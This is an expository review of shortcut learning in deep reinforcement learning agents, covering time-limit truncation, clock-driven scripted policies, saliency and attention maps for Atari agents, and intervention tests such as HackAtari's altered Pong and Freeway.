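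According to Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API*, only one of the top four Google results for "DQN tutorial" in July 2022 correctly distinguished termination from truncation. The developers chose a change that broke old programs because a backward-compatible signal would have let faulty code keep running without warning.

*Learning to Locomote* (2020) had already reported that correcting the error by bootstrapping at time limits significantly improved results for simulated robots, especially Ant and HalfCheetah, which reach the limit more often. *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes implementations that avoided the problem by assuming that time-outs never happen, or happen only on the last step of a batch. The robots in that paper do not observe the episode time, so their critic cannot predict a time-out.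 When one occurs, the training code adds the missing future value to the reward.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls the distinction between termination and truncation the most consequential implementation detail. *Bridging the Gap* (2026), which trains legged robots with SAC, explains why truncation is harder to handle with SAC than with PPO. PPO uses each batch of experience immediately, so it can calculate the value at a cut-off once and keep it, but SAC reuses old experience, and a stored value goes out of date as the critic and policy change. The remedy is to store the last state before the reset, which the simulator does not expose by default, and recalculate its value at each update.

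*Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) instead lets episodes run past their nominal limit, so that less of the return is missing. If rewards are at most r_max, stopping n steps after the limit leaves out no more than

$$\frac{r_{\max}\,\gamma^{\,n}}{1-\gamma}$$

from the return at any step before the limit. With rewards of at most 1 and γ = 0.99, 459 extra steps keep the error below 1.

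The length of the time limit can also affect published scores. *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations* (Hundal, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) compared PPO libraries on 56 Atari games. The three best libraries differed significantly in nine games. Two of them ended episodes at 108,000 frames, while the third, Baselines, allowed longer episodes. Giving all three the same limit removed the significant differences in three of those games. The Baselines score fell from 2.09 million to 0.85 million in Atlantis and rose from −14.2 to −3.9 in Tennis.

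### How a clock becomes a script

A time input can also let a policy choose actions without using the scene. Pardo and colleagues point out that if a task has a fixed start and no randomness, an optimal policy can rely on the time alone. Such a policy is a memorized list of actions, such as running right until step 180, jumping, and running again, and the clock gives the agent's place in the list. Suau and colleagues count this as policy confounding, because the step count indicates the agent's location only while the agent follows its usual route.

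Elapsed time also legitimately affects the return in the Sonic benchmark, where Nichol and colleagues made the bonus for finishing a level fall steadily from 1,000 points at the start to zero at step 4,500. Information about time can therefore help the critic estimate the return. But each step of delay reduces the bonus by the same 0.22 points, so until the limit is close, the bonus gives the agent no reason to treat a pit differently at step 500 than at step 1,500.

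Some policies use a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict actions from a sequence of earlier steps. *UniMASK* (2022) reports that giving such a network each step's number in the episode greatly increased overfitting, and it mostly uses positions within a short excerpt instead. *Online Decision Transformer* (2022) reports that removing the step number improved further training on some simulated-robot tasks. The paper kept the step number for AntMaze, a navigation task, where the network needed it to join parts of different routes.

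*First return, then explore* (2020) notes that the random waits at the start of Atari games create only 30 starting states, few enough to memorize. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* reports that the waits have no effect in Freeway.

### A test for a clock shortcut

Hiding the clock harms both an agent that needs it for a deadline and one that follows a script, so this test is not enough to identify a shortcut. Varying the agent's start time, the real horizon and the displayed clock separately is more informative. The table shows the expected behaviour of three types of policy after training on 300-step episodes with a visible countdown and a reward for distance.

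| Change | Ignores the clock | Uses it only for the deadline | Uses it as a script |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent takes over 50 steps into a recorded run, with the countdown at 300 and 300 steps left | Acts on its new position | Acts on its new position | Repeats its opening moves in the wrong place |
| Countdown starts at 250, with 300 steps left | No change | Final dive comes 50 steps early | Every move comes 50 steps early |
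| Countdown starts at 300, with 250 steps left | No change before the cut-off | No change before the cut-off, which comes before the dive | No change before the cut-off |
| Countdown starts at 250, with 250 steps left | No change before the cut-off | Final dive comes 50 steps early, at the right time | Every move comes 50 steps early |

The third change is a control. An agent cannot react to a deadline it cannot see, so any loss of score comes from the shorter episode. A wrong countdown alone shows whether the agent uses the clock, but the first and last changes show what it uses the clock for. In tasks such as the queue of cars, a deadline affects the right action much earlier, so the agent should be compared with the best policy for each deadline. The altered clock should stay within the range seen in training, because an unfamiliar reading could disrupt the network for other reasons.

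Zhang and An (2026), in *Is Your Robot's Memory Just a Clock?*, ran similar tests on simulated robots that had learned by imitation. In one task, the robot has to pick up and place a cube a given number of times and then press a button. Its memory holds 32 frames spread evenly over the episode, each stamped with its time step. When the stamps ran at 1.5 times their normal speed and the frames stayed the same, the robot's successes fell from 47 to 18 in 50 episodes, and in every failure it pressed the button too early. When the stamps ran at half speed, the robot made extra repetitions.

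Two five-second pauses, during which nothing in the scene changed, cut the robot's success rate to 16 in 50. When the frames from the pauses were kept out of memory and the time stamps did not advance, success returned almost to normal. The robot had learned to use elapsed time to judge how much work it had completed. In the demonstrations, elapsed time alone predicted the number of completed repetitions in 89 per cent of cases.

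Liang and colleagues found a similar response to incorrect timing in robots that do need to measure time. One task required pressing a button for 3.0 to 3.5 seconds, and another required crossing a passage 6 to 9 seconds after a signal. Halving the time intervals supplied to the policy delayed its actions, doubling them made it act earlier, and either change reduced success to zero. These tasks require a policy that depends on time, so the failures came from the incorrect intervals, whereas in the cube task a pause should not have affected the count.

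Removing time stamps did not eliminate the shortcut in the cube task. Zhang and An trained a policy without them, and pauses still cut its success to 21 in 50 because the uneventful frames took up space in memory. Adding pauses to the training data made the robot worse at counting even when no pause occurred. Making memory advance only when something in the scene changed worked better. In a second counting task, this raised success after failed grasps from 13 to 43 in 50 without retraining, though it would not suit a robot whose task is to wait.

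## What saliency and attention maps reveal

Song and colleagues used saliency maps to find that the Sonic agents relied on the scoreboard, then covered the scoreboard to measure the effect. Saliency maps can reveal cues that researchers hadn't thought to change, but their reliability depends partly on the method used to produce them.

### Blurring one region at a time

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, blur a small region of the current frame, run the network again and measure how much its outputs change. For a frame I and a location (i, j), the altered frame is

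$$I' = I \odot (1 - M) + B \odot M$$

Here B is a blurred copy of the frame, ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel, and M is a soft round mask that is strongest at (i, j) and fades with distance. The saliency of the location is half the squared change in the outputs:

$$S_\pi(i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_a \big(z_a(I) - z_a(I')\big)^2 \qquad S_V(i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(V(I) - V(I')\big)^2$$

The logit z_a is the network's raw score for action a, before it turns the scores into probabilities. The second formula gives a separate map for the value estimate. Greydanus and colleagues used 80-by-80-pixel frames and tested one location every five pixels in each direction, so each map takes 256 extra runs of the network.

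Gradient maps take less computation than masking methods. They show how strongly the output would respond to a tiny change in each pixel, but those changes may produce images that no game would show, and the maps are often hard to read. Masking methods cover part of the image. A grey square removes information but also adds edges and a colour that the network may react to. Blurring adds less to the image. In Pong, for example, blurring the ball mainly makes its position less certain. LIME, a general-purpose method, divides the image into irregular segments that roughly follow the outlines of objects, deletes different combinations of them, and fits a simple model to the results.

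### Hint pixels and a survey of students

Greydanus and colleagues tested whether their saliency maps could expose a misleading cue by adding one to Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders. They trained agents to imitate an expert player, with "hint pixels" at the top of each frame that encoded the expert's most probable action. Control agents were trained the same way, but with random hint pixels. After three million frames, all the agents scored at or above human level, and the researchers could not tell the two groups apart by watching them play. The maps clearly differed in all three games, and the hint pixels stood out only for the agents whose hints encoded the expert's action.

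Thirty-one students then watched one agent of each kind play Breakout, first without saliency maps and then with them. The table gives the percentage of students who chose each answer when asked which agent had the more robust strategy.

| Answer | Video only | Video with maps |
|---|---|---|
| Control agent | 35.5 | 58.1 |
| Hint-pixel agent | 48.4 | 25.8 |
| Can't tell | 16.1 | 16.1 |

The rise from 35.5 to 58.1 per cent amounts to seven students, and a quarter of the group still chose the wrong agent. The maps helped more with the simpler question of what information the hint-pixel agent mainly used. Without maps, 67.7 per cent said the ball, while the same percentage said the hint pixels when they had maps.

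Hint pixels are easy to spot in a saliency map because they stay in one place and fully determine the correct action. A clock or a patch of scenery that only partly determines the action would probably stand out less.

### Atari agents without planted cues

Greydanus and colleagues also mapped agents that had learned from reward in the ordinary games. Their Pong agent beat the built-in opponent more than 95 per cent of the time, often with a shot the opponent could not return. As the ball approached and the agent lined up this shot, the map highlighted little except the agent's own paddle and hardly marked the ball. They concluded that the agent was exploiting the game's predictability and had overfitted to this opponent.

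A less damning reading is possible because the agent had a memory and the method blurs only the latest frame. If the agent could work out the ball's path from earlier frames, blurring the ball in one frame would change little, even if the agent depended on having seen it.

In the racing game Enduro, where the agent played below human level, the map highlighted the distant mountains instead of a nearby car that the agent needed to avoid. Greydanus and colleagues suggest that the agent used the mountains to steer. In Ms. Pac-Man, several partly trained agents seemed to locate the character by the corridors, whose appearance changes as she eats the dots. Their maps did not highlight the ghosts. This led the researchers to check the reward, which did not penalize the agent for being caught by a ghost. The agents had little incentive to watch for ghosts, so the reward was at least partly at fault.

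All of these explanations are hypotheses, and similar ones have often failed when researchers tested them by changing the game.

### Does the map reflect the network?

The blur formula can give a high score to a region that has no effect on the agent's choice. Suppose blurring one region changes the logits of three actions from (2, 1, 0) to (3, 2, 1). The action probabilities stay the same, but S is 1.5. Blurring another region changes the logits from (1.1, 1.0, 0) to (1.0, 1.1, 0), which reverses the agent's preference between the first two actions, but S is 0.01.

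Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, found evidence of a related problem. They compared five saliency methods on DQN agents in four games. In one test, they replaced the network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting with the output layer. Randomizing the output layer makes the network's decisions meaningless, so a faithful map should change greatly at that first step. The maps made by blurring parts of the input changed less than they should have. When Huber and colleagues scored each region only by its effect on the chosen action, these maps became much more sensitive to the output layer.

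A second test starts with a completely obscured frame and reveals the pixels in order of saliency, 84 at a time. If the map is right, the network's output for its original action should recover quickly. The table gives average scores for this recovery in Ms. Pac-Man, measured by the predicted return. Higher scores are better.

| Saliency method | Hidden pixels are black | Hidden pixels are random noise |
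|---|---|---|
| Covering patches in black | 3.08 | 0.54 |
| Blurring | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| Random map | 0.53 | 0.85 |

The method that covers patches in black did very well when the test also used black, but when the test used noise, both methods did worse than a random map. Scores varied widely from frame to frame, and no method did best in every version of the test. A map may therefore show only how sensitive the agent is to one way of altering the image.

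The choice of method also affects whether a score display appears to matter. Four of the methods regularly highlighted the score, but none of the SARFA maps that Huber and colleagues inspected did. SARFA is designed to isolate what affects the chosen action, whereas DQN's outputs combine the merits of each action with the value of the situation, which the score helps predict. A highlighted score may therefore mean that the network uses it to predict reward but not to choose between actions.

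*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that agents' maps become more like records of human gaze as training progresses. This resemblance is weak evidence that the maps are faithful, because an agent can earn the same score as a person by using different information. Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026), in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, point out that Greydanus and colleagues could verify their maps only in the hint-pixel experiment, where they had inserted the cue themselves. Nobody knows in advance what information a trained network uses, so there is usually nothing to check a map against.

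Maier and colleagues rebuilt the Atari console as a differentiable program. It exactly reproduces the memory and screen of a reference emulator in 64 games. Every step from the joystick to the screen is known, so researchers can check whether an explanation method traces a pixel back to its real cause. A method that fails this test deserves little trust elsewhere, but passing doesn't guarantee that it will work on a trained agent, whose network is a different kind of system.

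### Agents with attention built in

Another approach is to build the map into the agent, so that all visual information has to pass through it. Mott, Zoran and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents*, did this for Atari. A convolutional network turns the screen into a grid of 27 by 20 positions, each with a key vector k and a value vector v (here just a list of features, unrelated to expected return). At each step, the agent's memory produces four query vectors. For a query q, the attention weight on each position and the resulting summary are

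$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q\cdot k_{ij})}{\sum_{i'j'}\exp(q\cdot k_{i'j'})} \qquad \text{summary} = \sum_{ij} A_{ij}\,v_{ij}$$

The decision-making part of the network receives only the four summaries, not the full grid. The agent's median score across the Atari games was 407 per cent of human level, compared with 285 per cent for a network without attention.

To check the maps, Mott and colleagues set every weight below a tenth of the map's maximum to zero. Scores did not fall in any of the four games they tried, so the agent did not need the dim areas. They also pasted an extra fish into the image in Seaquest, a submarine game, at a time and place where fish never appear. The agent turned towards it and fired. The shot had no effect because the fish existed only in the image, and the agent turned back and fired again. This is better evidence than the map alone that the agent responds to fish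 rather than just memorizing when they arrive.

The attention maps are less precise than they look, because the convolutional network has its own memory and the vector at one position can contain information from neighbouring areas and earlier frames. Even with the bottleneck, the agent still used the score display and often attended to it. Mott and colleagues think the display helped the agent estimate value.

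### Ten patches of a racing track

In *Neuroevolution of Self-Interpretable Agents*, Tang, Nguyen and Ha (2020) made the bottleneck much narrower. Their agent divides the image into 529 overlapping patches and compares every patch with every other to rank them by importance. It passes only the positions of the top ten, not their contents, to a small controller. Because selecting the top ten is not differentiable, they trained the network, which has only 3,667 parameters, by evolution instead of gradient descent.

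They then changed the scenery in a car-racing game without retraining. A score above 900 counts as solving the game.

| Agent | Original | New colours | Black bars at the sides | Red blob in the background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 865 | 505 | 615 | 855 |
| Encoder trained to reconstruct images | 901 | 655 | 166 | 446 |
| Ten patches | 914 | 866 | 900 | 898 |

The ten-patch agent's performance fell little in any of these tests. A new colour can affect the agent only by changing which patches it selects, and the modifications tested mostly left that selection unchanged. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their modifications suited attention-based methods and left the objects that matter to the task unaltered.

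Larger changes did alter what the agent's attention selected. When a fake lane ran alongside the road, the agent moved into it and drove there. When a video replaced the grass, the agent stopped and attended to a cat. With random noise in the background, its average score fell to −58. *The Sensory Neuron as a Transformer* (2021) also reports that the agent fails when the background changes drastically, and that combining it with another method helped in only a few of the altered scenes.

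Training the agent from scratch in the noisy version did not teach it to select the road. All ten patches landed on noise, yet it averaged 577 points, apparently by steering away from the noise. From its map, the agent would seem to be ignoring the road, although the noise marked the road's edges. Limiting how much an agent can select therefore does not ensure that it selects what matters. A tighter limit also lowered the score, which was 452 with five patches and 660 with twenty.

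### Reading and editing a CoinRun network

Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding RL Vision*, looked inside a PPO network trained on CoinRun, the game with generated levels and a coin at the far right. They asked how each feature in the third of five convolutional layers contributed to the value estimate. If a is the layer's output for an image and F is the rest of the network, the contributions are

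$$a \odot \int_0^1 \nabla F(\alpha a)\,d\alpha$$

which add up to F(a) − F(0), the value estimate minus what it would be if the layer were silent. Hilton and colleagues grouped the layer's channels into a few features and labelled each one by the pieces of game images that activated it most. Several corresponded to recognizable objects, including coins, buzzsaws and enemies.

The maps explained some odd jumps in the value estimate. It once rose from 95 to 98 per cent because the network mistook a curved yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin. Another time it fell from 94 to 85 per cent, mainly because the agent's crouching figure against a mottled background resembled a buzzsaw. Each error lasted one step and did not affect play.

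Hilton and colleagues tested their labels by removing one feature at a time. They edited the next layer's weights to block the signal for either buzzsaws or enemies moving left, then ran each network on 10,000 levels. The table gives the percentage of levels lost to each hazard.

| Network | Buzzsaws | Enemies moving left | Enemies moving right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
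| Buzzsaw feature removed | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 |

The edits had the effects expected from the labels, which is stronger evidence for the labels than a plausible-looking map. But the labels were incomplete. The original network lost 32.2 per cent of levels to buzzsaws when they were invisible, more than the edited network lost to visible ones, so the edited network must still have been detecting many buzzsaws by other means.

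Correlated objects also make the contributions hard to interpret. Coins and long walls both appear at the end of every CoinRun level. To raise its estimate by 2 points there, a network could assign 1 point to each, or 3 to the coin and −1 to the wall, with nearly the same result. As in the one-number model of the spurious cue, training does not determine how the weight is divided.

### The diversity hypothesis

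Hilton and colleagues could find meaningful features only in networks trained on many levels. In a network trained on 100 levels, the features focused on irrelevant background objects, and the value estimate rose smoothly, as if the network had memorized the number of steps left. They proposed that interpretable features tend to arise if and only if training is diverse enough at the relevant level of abstraction. CoinRun varies how objects are arranged but draws them from a small set of pictures. This would explain why the clearest features detected objects, while earlier layers seemed to detect memorized colour patterns.

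To test this, they trained two networks for each number of levels, and two researchers judged how many of the features made sense. The table shows the average results.

| Training levels | New levels solved (%) | Features judged interpretable (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.0 | 20.0 |
| 300 | 67.3 | 12.8 |
| 1,000 | 74.2 | 14.4 |
| 3,000 | 90.1 | 35.0 |
| 10,000 | 97.5 | 68.1 |
| 30,000 | 98.8 | 84.7 |
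| 100,000 | 99.3 | 83.8 |

Generalization and interpretability both rose overall with the number of training levels, but between 100 and 1,000 levels the networks solved more new levels without becoming easier to interpret. The interpretability ratings were also unreliable. In a 100-level network, one researcher rated 52.5 per cent of the features as interpretable and the other only 8.75 per cent. The raters could sometimes guess the number of training levels from the value curves, and they stopped rating once the trend seemed clear. Hilton and colleagues call the hypothesis "highly unproven". If it is right, feature maps are hardest to read in the networks that overfit most.

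Another technique generates an image that strongly activates a chosen feature. For CoinRun it produced only clouds of colour, even after generated pictures of objects were used in training to add visual variety. The researchers suspect that an agent can still solve the game by recognizing small arrangements of pixels.

### Following attention through training

More recent work relies less on individual saliency maps. In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) compute saliency mainly by passing the network's output backwards through its layers and dividing it among the inputs that contributed to it. They add up the saliency within each object, such as the ball or the score display, and average it over the same 50 frames throughout training. Large or brightly coloured objects may still receive too much saliency, but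 because the frames never change, any change in saliency during training must come from the network's weights.

In Breakout, agents trained with DQN and a variant, QR-DQN, ended with about 60 per cent of their saliency on the bricks, compared with about 20 per cent for agents trained with PPO and A2C, another actor-critic method. When Beylier and colleagues changed the colour of the bricks, the DQN and QR-DQN agents lost almost all their reward at some stages of training, while the PPO and A2C agents played about as well as before. Changing the score display or the wall, both of which had little saliency, did not measurably affect any of the agents.

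PPO and QR-DQN earned similar scores in the unaltered game, so the scores alone would not have revealed this weakness. Beylier and colleagues attribute the focus on bricks partly to the replay buffer, the store of old experience that protected DQN from policy confounding in the small mazes.

In a version of Pong with a second, unrewarded ball, the agents' saliency was concentrated on the rewarded ball, but some fell on the other. In a test where they could hit only one of the two balls, the agents still sometimes chose the unrewarded one.

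Results were more ambiguous for a simulated arm that had to press the button matching a colour on a screen. When the buttons never moved, the agent could rely on the arm's position, and its maps gave the buttons little weight. When the buttons shifted by 10 centimetres during training, the agents' maps gave the buttons more weight, but their average score was −4.5 points, compared with 76.4 for fixed buttons. The difference is consistent with overfitting to fixed positions, but the moving-button task is also harder. Testing the agents trained on fixed buttons with the buttons moved would separate the two explanations.

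## Testing reliance on a cue by changing the game

Moving the buttons for agents that had trained only with fixed ones would be an intervention, a deliberate change to one feature of the game to see whether the agent's behaviour depends on it. Saliency methods also intervene, but only on the finished image. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, explain the difference with a causal chain in which the game's state determines the picture, the picture determines the network's outputs, and the outputs determine the agent's actions. Blurring part of the picture doesn't change the state, so the network may receive a frame that the game would never draw. If the experimenter changes the state instead, the game draws the new picture itself. Play can then continue, so the experimenter sees what the agent does next and how many points it wins or loses.

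A heat map also shows where a network is sensitive, but not how the network uses that region. If a map of Pong highlights the opponent's paddle, the agent may be aiming away from the paddle, or it may be using the paddle to work out where the ball is. Only the second is a shortcut, and the map can look the same in both cases.

### Forty-six claims and three tests

Atrey and colleagues searched 90 papers that cited saliency methods for reinforcement learning and found 11 that used saliency maps as evidence for claims about agents, 46 claims in all. The papers treated the bright regions as the agent's focus in all 46 claims, and in 40 they also explained what the agent had learned. Only three claims had further experimental support. For one, this was just more saliency maps from additional runs. For the other two, it came from altering the image, for example by adding an object.

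Some claims were hard to test. One was that an agent had noticed a diver but mistaken it for an enemy, and it is unclear what experiment could show that the agent had not made this mistake. Atrey and colleagues recommend stating separately which objects are salient, what the agent has learned to recognize, and what it does as a result. An experimenter can then change the objects and check whether the agent responds as claimed.

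The change has to suit the claim being tested. Most saliency methods use distortions, which alter pixels but not the state of the game. A semantics-preserving intervention alters the state but keeps the relevant concept; a mirror image of a wall with a hole in it is still a wall with a hole. A "fat-hand" intervention also alters something else that matters. For example, moving the character to a new place also changes which enemies are near.

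### A mirrored tunnel and a false score

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. A well-known explanation of agents' skill is that they learn to dig a tunnel through the wall and aim the ball at it. Atrey and colleagues trained an actor-critic agent whose saliency map was bright around the tunnel. They then moved the tunnel using Toybox, a reimplementation of Atari games that lets experimenters set every element of the state.

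When they mirrored the bricks, the bright region did not follow the tunnel to the other side, even when they mirrored the ball and paddle too. Sliding the wall to the left made the tunnel less salient and sliding it to the right made it more salient, so the map depended on where the tunnel was on the screen. This undermines the map as evidence that the agent was aiming at the tunnel. However, the experiment measured saliency and not where the ball went, so it does not show that the agent would have failed to aim at a tunnel elsewhere.

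The experiment on Amidar measured both. In this game, the character has to cover a network of passages while avoiding enemies, and the score display was often as salient as the character. Amidar is deterministic, so an agent that repeats a familiar route could use the score to tell how far along it is. Atrey and colleagues altered the displayed score in four ways. They froze it at a number between 0 and 200, counted it down from 3,000, reset it to zero every 5 to 20 steps, or replaced it at similar intervals with a random number from 1 to 200.

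In averages over 50 runs, these changes hurt play during the first 1,000 steps to different degrees, usually because the agent died early. The resets and random numbers, which put the scores out of order, caused the clearest harm. But the display's saliency changed in almost the same way whatever the display showed. The correlation between the change in saliency and the change in reward ranged from 0.04 to 0.27, and only one correlation was significant. Someone with only the saliency maps could not have predicted which changes would hurt play most.

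The agent's play therefore depended on the display. The experiment does not show whether the agent used the number as a place marker or whether the randomly changing digits disrupted the network for some other reason. Although the random numbers were small, the agent would never have seen a score jump up and down in training.

When Atrey and colleagues watched the saliency maps, enemies also seemed to become more salient as they approached the character. Measurements over 1,000 frames showed no consistent relation between distance and saliency. When the researchers moved the enemies nearer or farther away, the correlation between the two stayed between −0.06 and 0.04.

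### The opponent's paddle in Pong

Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, discovered the Pong shortcut by reading an agent's rules. Their agents, called SCoBots, start from a list of the objects on the screen and their positions, rather than choosing actions directly from pixels. Fixed functions then compute relations such as the vertical distance between two objects. A small network trained with PPO chooses actions from these numbers, and an algorithm converts the trained network into a decision tree that people can read. In one Pong position, the tree chose its move from the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball.

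The opponent's paddle lags only slightly behind the ball. Delfosse and colleagues let a random agent play for 100,000 frames, recorded the heights of the paddle and the ball every ten frames, and found a correlation of 0.996 between them. The ball also flickers on the screen, so the paddle may be a more reliable guide to the ball's height.

With a correlation this high, watching ordinary play can hardly reveal which object an agent follows. Suppose an agent moves its paddle to the height

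$$y = \alpha b + \beta e + \text{noise}$$

where b is the ball's height and e is the opponent's. An observer could estimate α and β from recorded frames by regression. Compared with a case in which b and e vary independently, the variance of each estimate is larger by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{1 - r^2} = \frac{1}{1 - 0.996^2} \approx 125$$

so the observer needs about 125 times as many independent frames for the same precision. The factor would be different in a strong agent's games, where the ball gets past the opponent more often than in random play.

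Delfosse and colleagues instead broke the link between ball and opponent in two altered versions of Pong. In one, the opponent is invisible but keeps playing. In the other, called "lazy enemy", the opponent stands still after returning the ball until the agent has hit it back. Their ordinary PPO agents, which used convolutional networks, averaged 16.4 points in normal Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21. Saliency maps for PPO and DQN agents had highlighted both paddles and the ball, which looks like a sensible basis for play. With the opponent hidden, the PPO agents, the SCoBots and several DQN agents dropped to about the level of random play.

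Delfosse and colleagues fixed the problem in SCoBots simply by deleting the opponent from the list of objects and training the agents without it. These agents averaged 17.5 points in normal Pong, compared with 17.2 for SCoBots trained without this guidance, and they could also play against the invisible opponent. They won with steep shots that the opponent had trouble reaching, so a good player doesn't need to see the opponent. Another fix kept the opponent visible but rewarded agents for keeping their paddle level with the ball, and these agents did not rely on the opponent either.

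Both remedies require someone who already knows which object is misleading. The SCoBots also received almost perfect object positions, taken from the console's memory. When Delfosse and colleagues hid 5 per cent of the objects at random and added errors of about three pixels, neural-network versions of the agents learned about as well as before in eight of nine games.

### Editing the console's memory

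The altered Pong games come from *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024), a toolkit for changing Atari games without their source code. While a game is running, the toolkit overwrites selected cells in the console's memory, and the game draws its screen from the altered values. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses ten lanes of traffic, cells 77 to 86 contain the colours of the cars, so setting them all to zero makes every car black. Other cells control how the cars move.

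Pong stores the height of the opponent's paddle in cells 21 and 50, but the game overwrites cell 50 at the next step, so only a change to cell 21 has any effect. To make the opponent lazy, the toolkit compares the ball's last two positions to determine its direction. Whenever the ball is heading for the agent, the toolkit returns the opponent's paddle to the height where it last touched the ball.

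Delfosse and colleagues trained PPO agents on the original games and tested them on both the original and altered versions. They also trained new agents on each altered game to check whether it could be learned. At least three people practised each original game and then played both versions. The table gives average scores.

| Game and change | PPO, original game | Same agents, altered game | PPO trained on altered game | People, original game | People, altered game |
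|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, lazy opponent | 16.0 | −12.6 | 18.1 | −13.7 | −12.2 |
| Freeway, all cars black | 31.4 | 24.6 | 32.7 | 21.7 | 29.3 |
| Freeway, all cars at one speed | 31.4 | 20.4 | 29.1 | 21.7 | 22.4 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 2,312 | 456 | 2,228 | 4,592 | 6,149 |
| Space Invaders, no shields | 724 | 496 | 1,181 | 640 | 726 |
| Boxing, one arm only | 90.9 | 1.9 | 82.2 | 0.6 | −12.8 |
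| Donkey Kong, no barrels | 3,480 | 0 | 0 | 7,320 | 50,000 |
| Kangaroo, no enemies | 1,838 | 0 | 0 | 2,344 | 12,200 |

Agents trained against the lazy opponent did slightly better than agents in normal Pong, so the altered game is no harder to learn. The original agents' scores fell by almost 29 points because of what they had learned from playing the normal opponent. People's scores did not fall, but they were poor Pong players, and they scored nearly the same against the lazy opponent as the original agents did. The comparison between people and agents is therefore about changes in score rather than skill at the game.

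The zero scores in Donkey Kong and Kangaroo are little evidence of reliance on misleading cues, because agents trained on the altered games also scored zero. Removing the hazards also removed rewards available along the way, such as those for punching monkeys in Kangaroo, and the agents had not learned to reach the end of the level. Atrey and colleagues use the term "fat-hand interventions" for changes of this kind.

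Delfosse and colleagues' 2025 study of several algorithms and network designs focused on simplified games. They point out that most robustness tests make a task harder, which lowers people's scores too. Simplifying a game shows the difference between agents and people more clearly, because a player who understands the game should do at least as well as before.

The agents' scores dropped sharply and systematically on the simpler versions, while people's did not. Delfosse and colleagues take this as evidence that the agents relied on shortcuts. Unlike the agents, the people already had a lifetime's experience with moving objects, so the result is weaker evidence of how quickly a person without that experience would learn the intended rule.

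### Hiding the background but keeping the objects

Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention*, tested a compromise between raw pixels and lists of objects. Their method, OCCAM, finds the objects in each frame and blanks out everything else, so a convolutional network still receives an image. The simplest version keeps the objects' appearance. Others replace each object with a plain box, shade the boxes by object type, or put each type in its own image layer.

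All the PPO agents in the next table scored a perfect 21 in normal Pong. The scores are interquartile means over three trained agents that played ten games each.

| What the network receives | Lazy opponent | Hidden opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary frames | −4.4 | – |
| Objects on a blank background | 20.0 | 21.0 |
| Plain boxes | 11.3 | 21.0 |
| Boxes shaded by type | 8.3 | 21.0 |
| One layer per type | 12.4 | 21.0 |
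| List of object properties | −21.0 | −20.9 |

Here the opponent's paddle stayed visible during training, and the network had no instruction to ignore it. Yet the agents that saw objects on a blank background performed almost as well when the opponent stopped moving. Blüml and colleagues therefore dispute the earlier view that fixing the Pong agent requires a symbolic description of the scene. They attribute the improvement to the combination of masking and convolutional filters, which respond to things that are close together. The ball has to touch the agent's own paddle, while the opponent is on the far side of the screen. When the input is a list of numbers instead of an image, that distance doesn't matter, and the network can use the opponent's height as easily as the ball's.

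This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because the agents that saw ordinary frames also used convolutional filters, and Pong's background is already almost plain. Scores for the three box versions also varied widely. With one layer per type, for example, reported scores ranged from −1 to 20.

Across 12 Atari games, masking protected agents much better against changes in appearance than against changes in how the game works. Recolouring an object has little effect when the network's input contains only boxes. In Freeway, however, changing the cars' behaviour still caused a large drop in performance, because the agents had learned to rely on particular patterns of movement.

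Masking can even make an agent more brittle if it hides something the agent needs. In River Raid, the player flies along a river, which OCCAM removes from the image because it is not an object. The masked agents still scored about 8,000 points, as much as an agent with ordinary frames, apparently because they had learned the river's course by playing. When Blüml and colleagues straightened the river, the agent with ordinary frames lost 15 per cent of its score, while the masked agents lost between 63 and 67 per cent.

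### Was it the cue or the unfamiliar picture?

Even a simplified game can differ from anything in a network's training. A network trained only on Pong with a left-hand paddle may produce poor outputs when that paddle is removed, whether or not it used the paddle to find the ball. A lower score on an altered game is therefore not enough to identify the cue the network relied on.

Retraining agents on the altered game, as Delfosse and colleagues did in 2024, rules out the possibility that the game has become too hard or lost its rewards. It does not rule out the possibility that the original agents did worse because the new picture was unfamiliar, since the retrained agents had time to get used to it.

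A better control for unfamiliarity is a second change that is at least as striking but leaves the suspected cue intact. *JAXtari* (2026), a version of the Atari benchmark designed for easy modification, offers several for Pong. Experimenters can turn the background navy blue, make the player's paddle red, shift the opponent sideways or fix the displayed score at zero. The opponent's height still tracks the ball after each of these changes. If an agent copes with all of them but fails when the opponent is lazy or moves at random, a general sensitivity to new images is unlikely to explain the failure. An agent that fails all of them may simply be sensitive to any change in the image.

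The results are also easier to interpret if the altered game is built from familiar parts. Making every Freeway car black creates a traffic pattern the agent has never seen, so the drop from 31.4 to 24.6 could mean that the agent used a car's colour to predict its speed, or that the uniform black disrupted its filters. Swapping the colours of two lanes would keep the colours familiar but pair them with the wrong speeds. In Pong, the lazy opponent is a more informative test than the hidden one because the paddles and ball still look normal and mainly the relation between them changes.

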